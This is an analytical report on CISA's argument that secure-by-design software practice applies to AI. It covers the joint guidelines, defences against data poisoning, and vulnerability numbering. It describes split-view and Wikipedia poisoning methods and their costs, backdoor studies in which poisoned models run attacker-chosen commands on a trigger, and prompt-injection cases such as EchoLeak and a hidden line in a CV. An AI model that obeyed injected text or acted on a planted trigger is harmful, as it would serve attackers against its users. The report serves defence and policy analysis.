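# CISA's view that secure-by-design software principles apply to AI systems

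## What secure by design means and how CISA extended it to AI

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the US Department of Homeland Security and helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, power grids and water systems. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (CISA, 2023) describes it as "the nation's cyber defense agency" and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. Since August 2023, CISA has held that AI systems are a type of software, that established security practice therefore applies to them, and that the companies that make them should be responsible for their security. This view grew out of Secure by Design, a campaign about software in general that CISA began in April 2023.

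### The three principles

The campaign began with the complaint that software companies have long sold flawed products, repaired the flaws after customers had installed them, and left customers to apply the repairs at their own expense. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* proposes an alternative. CISA wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of about a dozen other countries, and they issued it in April 2023 and revised it that October. It calls a product secure by design if its maker has built it so that it "reasonably protects" against attackers getting into devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies concede that such products will still have vulnerabilities, but they believe that a large share of flaws comes from a small number of root causes, which the maker can remove once for everyone.

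Secure by default is part of secure by design. It means a product comes with its safest settings already on, at no extra charge, much as a new car comes with seatbelts.

The guidance gives the most pages to one of its three principles, which asks makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. A company that accepts this principle judges itself more by what happens to its customers than by its own effort and spending. Suppose a researcher reports that a program accepts malicious text in one of its input fields. Many companies patch only that field, and attackers then find another route through the code that lacks the same check. A company that owned the outcome would send every input through one check, which would remove the whole class of flaw. The agencies are just as critical of "hardening guides", the manuals that tell customers how to lock down a product that shipped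 with risky settings. They object mainly because millions of customers, many with no security staff, repeat work that a few manufacturers could do once. When attackers break into a customer's system while a protective feature is off, CISA wants the maker to say whether the feature would have stopped the attack and, if so, to consider turning it on for everyone.

Under the next principle, radical transparency and accountability, companies should publish information they might prefer to keep private, such as how many of their customers use strong authentication. They should also provide complete and accurate records of known flaws. The standard label for each flaw is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public reference number that lets makers, customers and researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The guidance warns against holding a high number of CVEs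 against a company, since one that tests its code well will find and report more of them.

The remaining principle concerns leadership. Executives decide whether a safer design may delay a release, so the agencies want executives to treat security as a business priority. The agencies suggest regular meetings with senior executives about security, a named leader or team for software security, and promotion criteria that reward secure work. They admit that all this may raise development costs and that small manufacturers may struggle with much of it.

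Axios's report on the October revision, *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design*, described the guidelines as voluntary, though observers saw them as a step towards the Biden administration's aim of holding software makers liable for flaws in their products.

The October revision also covers AI by name. CISA and its partners say that it applies to manufacturers of AI systems and models, and that although some practices may need modification for AI, the three principles "apply to all AI systems". The principles concern who should carry responsibility and how openly, and a company can take responsibility for its customers' outcomes whether the flaw is in its code or its training data. There is more room for disagreement about the practices, because they are technical and whether a given one carries over depends on how the product works.

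### The argument of August 2023

CISA had already made the case for the practices two months before the revision. Its author on the AI side was Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, writing with Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser. The essay by Lai and Spring, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, is short and somewhat impatient in tone. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

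1. AI is a type of software.
2. Fundamental security practices apply to all software.
3. AI engineering has neglected those practices.
4. Flaws specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who compromises the underlying system can change the model's outputs anyway.
5. AI makers should therefore start with existing practice.

Lai and Spring begin by countering what they call the "mysticism" around AI. They describe AI as "software that does fancy data processing", producing predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning, though they add that, strictly, this describes machine learning. Few engineers would dispute that AI is software, but this does little to show how it should be secured, because a video game and the controller of a heart pacemaker are both software and nobody would secure them in the same way.

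The argument therefore depends more on the claim about practices. Lai and Spring name ten activities to which existing practice should apply, including design, data management, testing, vulnerability management, incident management and the retirement of old products. They support this generalisation with a handful of examples and do not show that the practice transfers for each activity, though perhaps a blog post can do no more.

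Lai and Spring describe neglect in terms of technical debt, the engineers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt and say commercial pressure to adopt AI will tempt developers to take on more of it. They cite no survey of AI companies or count of incidents, relying instead on what readers who work in the field already know.

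The claim about priority is the most interesting of the five and the most open to objection. The example is the adversarial input, a picture or object that an attacker has altered so that a model mislabels it. Such inputs can make a car misbehave on a road course or hide an object from security-camera software. The attacker's aim is to change the model's output. But if the server that runs the model has a known, unpatched flaw, an attacker can break in with well-practised methods and change the output directly. Defending the model against altered pictures therefore does little good while the server remains open. Fixing the server first is a sound rule, at least against attackers who can reach it, but it helps less against a person who can only hold a picture up to the camera.

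Four concrete demands come with the argument:

- **CVE identifiers.** AI engineers must adopt them, or something like them. Without a shared number for a flaw in a model, a hospital that uses the model has no simple way to learn that somebody has found the flaw, or to check whether a later version has fixed it.
- **Software bills of materials.** A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components a piece of software contains. When a flaw turns up in some widely used component, an organisation with good SBOMs can look up which of its products include it. Lai and Spring want the list to cover AI models and what those models depend on, including data.
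- **Memory-safe languages.** Systems that process model files should use programming languages that stop a program from reading or writing memory outside its proper bounds, a very old source of break-ins.
- **Safe handling of model files.** The same systems should guard against untrusted code. Some file formats for trained models can carry instructions that run when a user opens the file, so downloading a model from a stranger can be as risky as downloading a program.

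Engineers can meet the last two demands without a theory of AI. A malicious model file attacks the computer that loads it, and the defence is the same as for any other malicious file. CVE identifiers and SBOMs are harder to apply to AI, because both require engineers to treat a model, or a body of data, as a component with a name, a version and a list of known defects.

Lai and Spring concede that data management in AI has "important operational differences" from other software and that some security practices will need additions. They also accept that problems of assurance specific to AI, meaning grounds for confidence that the system behaves as it should, will remain after the ordinary work is done. They grant that adversarial inputs differ in practice from the problem of input validation, number 20 in the security community's public catalogue of common weaknesses, even if the two are alike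 in concept.

The essay goes furthest on privacy. Because attackers can sometimes recover training data by querying a model, it says a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to any model as tightly as access to its training data. Taken literally, that would rule out a public chatbot trained on confidential records. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's general message that AI makers mostly need to catch up with everyone else.

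### The Roadmap and what came of it

CISA released its Roadmap on 14 November 2023, two weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI. It sets out five lines of effort: use AI responsibly in the agency's own work, assure AI systems, protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI, collaborate with other agencies, foreign partners and the public, and expand AI expertise among the agency's staff. The introduction repeats the essay's reasoning almost word for word and adds a comparison with earlier generations of software whose makers put "the burden of security on the customer".

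The Roadmap also distinguishes between uses of the phrase "AI security", which has at least three meanings. It can mean using AI for cyber defence, such as detecting intrusions, protecting people from attackers who use AI, or the cybersecurity of AI systems themselves. The claim that AI is software concerns only the third. The other two are now large subjects of their own. For example, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, devoted *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) to how AI magnifies attacks and strengthens defence. The third meaning includes adversarial machine learning, which CISA describes as targeting weaknesses in the AI supply chain so that a machine-learning system behaves in ways its owner did not intend. CISA's examples include manipulating the training data.

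Four objectives under the second line of effort turned the essay into a work plan, and their fates differ.

**Objective 2.3** was to capture the breadth of AI systems in use across the federal government. CISA would evaluate SBOM formats and tools to confirm that they covered AI software. The agency's list of its AI publications, as of September 2025, includes no such evaluation. There has been much more progress on what an SBOM for AI should contain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea from Lai and Spring's essay to a G7 Cybersecurity Working Group vision statement, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and then to the guidelines that followed. In those guidelines, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA, follows the essay's reasoning that AI systems "are also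 software systems", so ordinary SBOMs remain valid for them but AI needs some further entries.

The further entries are all voluntary and fall into seven clusters, which include models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties. The list should give each model's name, version, lineage (the earlier model it derives from) and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file. Lineage could prove the most useful of these, because if somebody finds a hidden defect in a popular base model, the owner of a product built on a descendant can find out that the product's model derives from it.

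CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with seventeen partner bodies, sets general rules for SBOMs. It covers AI software but adds no elements for it, and it allows an SBOM to leave out "non-code files". On a plain reading, a company could omit its training data, and perhaps its model weights, and still meet the minimum. Companies would also have to adopt the G7 supplement to provide what Lai and Spring asked for in 2023.

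**Objective 2.4** promised best practices for acquiring, developing and operating secure AI systems, and CISA delivered more on it than on any other objective. Its publications list includes the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* of November 2023, meant for providers, and *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA's AI Security Center led and which is meant for organisations that run AI systems built by others. CISA covered acquisition less well, as nothing on the list is mainly a guide to buying AI.

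**Objective 2.5** covered vulnerability management and was the most testable of the four. CISA committed to developing tools for hardening and testing AI systems, and to writing guidance on red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It would add AI vulnerabilities to the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of known flaws. It would also run an operational test in which a real AI vulnerability went through coordinated disclosure, the process by which the person who finds a flaw and the maker of the product agree on how to fix and announce it.

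The list includes an article that fits AI red teaming into existing methods of software evaluation, and a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily share security information with CISA. It includes nothing on the database entries or the disclosure test, the two items that would have tested the essay's second premise in practice. Their absence is weak evidence that they never happened, since an agency can run a test without publishing anything about it.

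The CVE system has also had problems unrelated to AI models. In September 2026, as the number of CVEs surged, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not address software identifiers. These codes tie a flaw to a particular product, and AI models would need them too.

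Objective 2.6 was to bring AI into the Secure by Design programme and to build a "research pipeline" on the security of AI systems. The October revision of the principles had already named AI makers, so the first half was done on paper before CISA promised it. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the programme, resigned in April 2025, by which time some 300 firms had signed its pledge, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive described the campaign's future as in doubt. Bridget Bean, then the acting director, told CyberScoop that CISA's approaches would evolve but its commitment to the principles remained firm.

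Lord and Zabierek have since continued the campaign outside government. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, which announces a new nonprofit, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that the flaws AI tools are now finding in ordinary software belong to classes that security practitioners have understood for decades, and that responsibility should rest with software makers. Their argument is about AI as a tool for finding flaws, but it lends some support to Lai and Spring's priorities, because AI products also contain ordinary code, and the old flaws in that code are becoming easier to find.

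CISA's website now lists the Roadmap as archived. The Roadmap only covered the period to 2024, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that CISA has changed its view, and the SBOM rules of July 2026 still use the phrase "Since AI is software" as a reason. CISA's standing in AI policy is less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that public discussion of the administration's new task force on AI's cybersecurity risks had left CISA out, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency.

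## What the joint guidance asks of AI developers and operators

CISA's main instructions for AI makers are the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which it wrote with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The two agencies published them on 27 November 2023 with 21 other bodies, from 18 countries in all. The guidelines call for attention to AI's "novel security vulnerabilities" alongside the standard threats and do not rank the two, whereas Lai and Spring, in their essay that August, told AI makers to fix ordinary flaws first. The guidelines use "AI" to mean machine learning, and CISA stressed at the launch that they apply to all such systems, not only the most advanced. Contributors included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies the guidelines address.

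### Four stages, from design to operation

The guidelines follow a system through its life, and at each stage they mix old practice with new.

At the design stage, a provider should apply least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. Security staff have asked for this for decades, but choosing a model is a newer problem. The agencies want providers to consider how many parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) a model has, because size affects how much training data it needs and how well it handles changes in its inputs. They add that a simpler model may be easier to interpret, which isn't a concern for buyers of an ordinary database.

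During development, providers should hold their suppliers to the same standards they apply to other software, and have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier falls short. They should also document the sources of the training data and the model's limits and likely failures. An engineer can often work out what an undocumented program does by reading its code, but can learn much less from the numbers inside a model. If nobody recorded where the training data came from, the engineer may have no way to find out.

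Under the guidance, organizations that deploy a model should use access controls and keep sensitive code and data in separate environments. They should also monitor queries to the model, because an attacker who sends enough of them may be able to copy the model's behavior or reconstruct some of its training data without breaking into any system.

Once the system is running, automatic updates should be on by default, as with any other product. Providers should also log inputs, and they may need to check for inputs that differ sharply from the training data or that someone has crafted to fool the model.

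The guidelines set few thresholds. For instance, a provider should release a model only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", but the provider decides what is appropriate. The document can therefore help a company that wants to do well, but it is nearly useless for catching one that doesn't. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the NCSC's launch post, Claire W writes that the NCSC and CISA have promised to review the guidelines regularly.

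### Why responsibility falls on providers

In the guidelines, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and offers it under its own name. The agencies say that it is becoming uncommon for a system to involve just one provider and one user. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The vendor built it on a language model rented from a second company, which trained the model on data that a third collected. If the tool starts giving patients with chest pain the wrong priority, the hospital can't inspect the model or the data, and probably employs nobody who would know what to look for.

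The agencies give responsibility to providers because users usually lack the visibility or expertise to assess the risks. Each provider of a component should answer for the security of everyone further down the chain, in line with the secure-by-design principle of taking responsibility for customers' outcomes. The vendor in this example is responsible for giving the hospital a secure tool, but it also depends on the model company much as the hospital depends on the vendor. The guidelines are mainly for companies like this vendor, which build on models that others host, but the only things the vendor can do about the model itself are investigate the supplier before signing and choose another if the answers are poor.

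The joint guidance also makes an exception for risks that a provider cannot mitigate. In those cases, the provider should tell users about the risk they are accepting and advise them on safe use. This is reasonable for a rare flaw, but when nobody knows how to fix a flaw, it leaves users such as hospitals to deal with the problem after being warned.

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which CISA and five other agencies co-wrote, expands on the guidelines' advice about deployment and operation. The NSA intended it for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

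### The 2025 data security sheet

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance on securing data, the part of an AI system that looks least like software. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) runs to about twenty pages and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. It starts from the observation that models "learn their decision logic from data", so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

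Training data deserves the kind of protection that engineers already give to source code, as a bank's fraud filter shows. In an older filter, a programmer might have written a line that holds any transfer above $10,000 to a new account, and an attacker would have to edit that line to weaken it. A machine-learning filter instead learns what fraud looks like from past transfers that staff have labelled, so an attacker who slips in enough fraudulent transfers labelled as honest can weaken the filter without touching the code.

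The agencies recommend ten practices. Three establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it: recording its origins in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, checking its integrity, and having people sign their revisions. Five are ordinary data protection measures: trusted computing infrastructure, classification with access controls, encryption, secure storage and secure deletion. One covers privacy techniques, such as masking personal details or training on several local datasets without pooling them. The last is regular risk assessment.

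Apart from some of the privacy techniques, the listed practices would suit a payroll database about as well as a language model, which is good evidence for CISA's view that existing practice applies to AI. But most of them protect data that an organisation already holds. A company that trains on the open web collects text and pictures that outsiders control, and those outsiders can tamper with the material before the company's protections apply.

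The agencies then examine three risks: the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift. The supply chain is a risk because organisations use data, or models trained on data, that somebody else collected. Poisoned data has been altered on purpose, though the agencies also include missing metadata, statistical bias and accidental duplicates in this category. Data drift, which usually involves no attacker, occurs when the inputs to a working system stop resembling the data it learned from, making the system less accurate. For example, a merger may change which staff normally open which files.

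Operators need to tell drift from an attack, and the agencies offer a rule of thumb that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change an attack. But one of their own examples of drift, a data source switching from miles to kilometres, is an abrupt change. The rule also misses any attack designed to cause no visible change until the attacker wants one. Operators usually correct drift by retraining on recent data, which gives attackers another chance to poison the model, so the agencies want organisations to check new data as strictly as the original training set.

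### A lapsed domain and a hash

The sheet is at its most concrete on datasets that consist of web addresses. Many large collections of captioned images contain no images, partly because of storage costs and copyright. They list where each image was when the curator found it, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images afresh. This leaves room for an attack called split-view poisoning:

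1. A curator lists the address of a photograph of a dog, with its caption.
2. The owner of the website stops paying for the domain name, and it lapses.
3. A buyer registers the name and puts a different picture at the same address.
4. A company downloads the dataset and trains on the new picture with the old caption. The list itself has not changed.

The company can detect the swap with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can produce a different file with the same code. If the curator publishes the hash of the original photograph, the company can compare it with the hash of the picture it received and discard the picture if the two differ.

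Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, devised this attack and calculated the prices that the agencies quote. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of COYO-700M, a list of about 747 million images. An attacker may need far fewer than those roughly 75,000 images. In a test on their own copy of another dataset, the researchers replaced 1,000 of some 400 million images, and the resulting model mislabelled a picture of their choice 60% of the time. They also bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and, over six months, recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had carried out the attack and found none.

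Hashes stop this attack completely, but they can also reject harmless images. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, which changes the hash just as tampering does. A company that followed the advice strictly would have discarded about 60% of the images still online, most of them presumably harmless.

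### Wikipedia and the open web

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors usually undo vandalism quickly, so a poisoner needs good timing. Model developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, working through its articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article to within about half an hour in most cases. Since about a third of reversions took more than an hour, a well-timed edit had a fair chance of entering the snapshot and staying there after editors removed it from the live site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

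The agencies repeat the 6.5% figure as what an attacker "would be able to" achieve. But Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they expected blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing to keep a real attacker below that figure. The agencies recommend two remedies from the same 2023 study, which are to randomise the order of the snapshot or to hold it back while editors review recent changes. The researchers estimated that editors would catch 90% of vandalism if the delay were a day, compared with 50% if it were five minutes.

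Both defences rely on something trusted, either an original file or an attentive editor, and freshly crawled web pages have neither. Nobody made a trusted copy of the page to compare with, and legitimate pages change so much that a large change does not prove tampering. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, which would make poisoning more expensive. They also advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data to avoid it for now. Such an organisation would probably use a model that a larger company had trained, very likely on crawled data. The agencies want the larger company to certify that its data contained nothing *known* to be compromised, but this would not cover poisoning that nobody has found.

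CISA and its partners concede that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering at web scale, which they call "a best-effort endeavor". Providers are still responsible for the outcome under the secure-by-design principles.

### Whether clean data can outnumber poison

The sheet suggests that a developer that cannot find the poisoned examples can add clean ones to "outnumber" the poison until the model "forgets" it. This seems to avoid the filtering problem, but the agencies say the poisoned examples must be few. By this reasoning, the largest models should be the safest because they train on the most data.

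Five months later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a direct test of that reasoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including all the models at the two larger sizes, received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a standard ratio. At that ratio the largest models read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all at the two smaller sizes, received half or double the standard amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to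 create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets the trigger, by teaching the model to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so a twentyfold dilution gave no protection. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed.

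The advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data therefore fails as a defence against backdoors, even with the condition attached, since 250 documents are few by any standard. However, the agencies gave the advice under the heading of inaccurate information, where it may well work better. True statements about a vaccine in the training data can counteract a false claim about it, but clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so it can't counteract the backdoor in the same way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a model's general quality instead of backdoors and found that the damage grew with the poisoned share of the data. Their experiments don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens caused the damage, because each compared models trained on the same amount of text, so the two rose together.

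The hope that a backdoor will fade with further training has somewhat more support. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor and then continued training on only clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. The effect of clean data seems to depend on whether it comes after the poisoned data or alongside it.

Anthropic noted that the backdoors were simple and had low-stakes effects. The study also did not determine whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through, or whether an attacker could get 250 documents into a real training set. Two studies from 2026 address these questions.

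Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages, then simulated whether planted comments would survive text extraction and filtering. An attempt on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is within the reach of automated tools. The poison made a 1.3-billion-parameter model favour one brand over a rival 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but clean fine-tuning reduced the gap to under 3 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias after fine-tuning.

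Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and poisoned 0.1% of the early training data to make the models download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when they saw an ordinary file path containing a company's name. After fine-tuning on clean data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest, with 600 million. Perhaps fine-tuning corrects a general opinion more easily than a response to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

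When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, in a single run that also used a rarer trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. So 250 documents is not enough for every attack, and a complex behaviour may take far more. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a customer who tested one before buying it would not have noticed the poisoning. Many of the poisoned documents read like routine technical notes, so they are hard to filter out.

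Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what a model is about to do than to guarantee clean data. They suggest running the model in an isolated environment with least privilege and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These old security measures work without anyone having to find the poisoned data.

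## Where AI flaws resemble software flaws and where they differ

### Ordinary flaws in AI products

Langflow is a popular tool for building AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions through other software with little human intervention. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach a Langflew server over the network could send code to a feature meant only for checking code, and the server would run it without requiring a login. Paganini (2025), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, gave the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10. CISA added it to the catalogue on 5 May 2025, which means it had evidence of real attacks. CISA's assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248*, was that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total.

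GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248*, which reproduces the catalogue entry, classifies the flaw as missing authentication. A payroll program could have the same defect and would need the same repair. An attacker who can run code on the server has no reason to fool a model, so the case fits Lai and Spring's argument that AI makers should fix the conventional parts first.

Langflow also fits the complaint of neglect, because CISA kept adding its flaws to the catalogue. CISA added a second flaw in March 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017*. It added a third in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), and a fourth in August, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). At least three of the four required no login. The August flaw affected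 every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, including the one that fixed the 2025 flaw. Secure by Design asks software makers to remove whole classes of flaw, and Langflow's makers don't seem to have done so, though the four flaws may have had different causes in the code.

Neither a single product nor the catalogue can show that conventional flaws matter more than AI-specific ones. The catalogue lists only flaws with CVE identifiers, and many weaknesses in models never receive one.

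Four months before the essay, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) published *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop that Spring had helped to organise before joining CISA. They cautioned that the many exploitable flaws in ordinary software "should not distract" developers and policymakers from acting on AI flaws now. A company with enough staff can follow both pieces of advice, but a small one may have to choose. CISA's best reply is that attackers prefer the easiest route, which in Langflow's case was the missing login. But the easiest route depends on what the attacker can reach. Someone who can't reach the server may still be able to email its owner, and if a language model reads that email, patching the server won't help much.

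### Inputs that carry instructions

Lai and Spring granted that adversarial inputs differ in practice from failures of input validation, a program's checks on the data it receives. The difference matters even more for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user.

Many security engineers think of prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Suppose a hotel's website asks guests for a surname and looks up their booking. A careless programmer pastes the surname directly into a command written in SQL, the language used to query and change databases. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database treats it as part of the command, and the attacker may obtain every guest's details.

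This attack has a dependable fix called a parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap for the surname and supplies the surname separately, as a value. Whatever the attacker types, the database only looks for a guest with that name.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post the NCSC published in December 2025. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score applicants' CVs, and one applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may obey, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single run of text and processes all of it the same way, by predicting the next token. It has no equivalent of the gap in the database command, where text can only be data.

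Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, scan for attempted attacks, or train a model to prioritize its instructions. David C accepts that these measures reduce the risk, but describes them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that doesn't make one. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword a request indefinitely. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed and advises buyers to beware of any product claimed to stop it.

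Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. They can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A developer should therefore assume that an attacker may gain control of the model's tools, and use ordinary code to restrict what those tools can do, which limits the damage.

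David C recommends that a model processing text from some person should have no more privileges than that person has, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but could not open the company's files. The rule works even when the attacker fools the model, but it also restricts useful work. A customer service assistant often has to read a stranger's email and look up an order in the same task, which is much of the reason for having one.

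Prompt injection is a problem for Secure by Design, which holds that makers can remove many classes of flaw at the root. Parameterised queries do that for SQL injection, but nobody has found an equivalent for prompt injection. CISA could fairly reply that its definition only requires a product that "reasonably protects" against attackers, and that restricting a model's tools is an application of least privilege. Established practice still supplies the most reliable defence, but it limits the damage from prompt injection without removing the flaw.

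CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy of the prompt injection entry in the public catalogue of common weaknesses, places the flaw under command injection, in the same broad family as SQL injection. But according to its description, a model often has no way to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

SQL injection peaked around 2010, and better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

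### Whether a flaw in a model can have a number

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found a serious prompt injection flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot reads the email in the background, follows the instructions, collects sensitive material from internal files and conceals where the instructions came from. The victim doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft said it fixed the flaw before any customer was affected.

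EchoLeak received a CVE identifier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) classes it as command injection and rates its severity at 9.3. GCVE's *CWE-1427* also lists a CVE identifier for a prompt injection flaw that could expose private discussions on GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. So Lai and Spring were right that the CVE system could cover such flaws.

GitLab's number is more useful to customers than Copilot's. GitLab's record lists the affected versions, so a customer can check which one it runs and update, just as it would for any other flaw. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers cannot inspect the version or install a repair. In *CVE-2026-42824*, the record of a later command injection flaw in Copilot, Microsoft explains that customers have nothing to do and that the number exists to provide "further transparency". This serves the second principle of Secure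 by Design, but customers have to trust Microsoft that the repair works.

Both numbers also belong to products built on models, whereas Lai and Spring wanted identifiers to cover AI engineering generally. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that assigning a CVE to an individual model is usually a mistake. It sorts proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some describe flaws in the software around the model, and NVIDIA says the CVE should be assigned to that software instead. Others concern tampered models or poisoned data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply chain security. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or being easy to fool, which NVIDIA says doesn't meet the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability.

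Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, record a similar view. A working group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should receive identifiers, and it stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's position makes sense when the flaw is that anyone can fool the model with enough effort, since every current language model would need the same entry. It is less convincing for a defect specific to one model, such as a backdoor, because the owners of every product built on that model would want a shared reference for the defect. Supply chain tools could provide one, but only if their maintainers agree on how to name models and their versions.

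### Testing and repair

Someone who reports a software flaw normally has to show the maker how to reproduce it. One bad answer from a model may be a fluke, and a hundred more attempts might produce three more bad answers or none. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) therefore argue that reports of flaws in machine-learning models, unlike ordinary bug reports, must meet a threshold of statistical validity.

CISA published its reply to this kind of objection in November 2024. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, argue that testing AI is a branch of software testing, which has more than four decades of experience behind it. They take three supposed peculiarities of AI and find each of them in older software:

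- **Danger to people.** In 1986 flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.
- **Unfamiliar conditions.** Automatic braking software has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians, whether or not it contains any AI.
- **Unpredictability.** The Therac-25 flaw was a race condition, in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such flaws come and go and can be very hard to reproduce. In the web server NGINX, a change to a byte or so of input could hand an attacker control of the machine.

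Software testers already deal with failures that appear only some of the time, such as those caused by race conditions. They repeat the test, record the conditions and estimate how often it fails, and they can do the same with an AI model.

Spring and Bawa overreach when they cite Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to software in general, but it doesn't make all software equally hard to predict. Engineers only need to check the program they are writing, and they can write it in a way that makes its behaviour easier to check. Nobody yet knows how to do much of this with a large language model.

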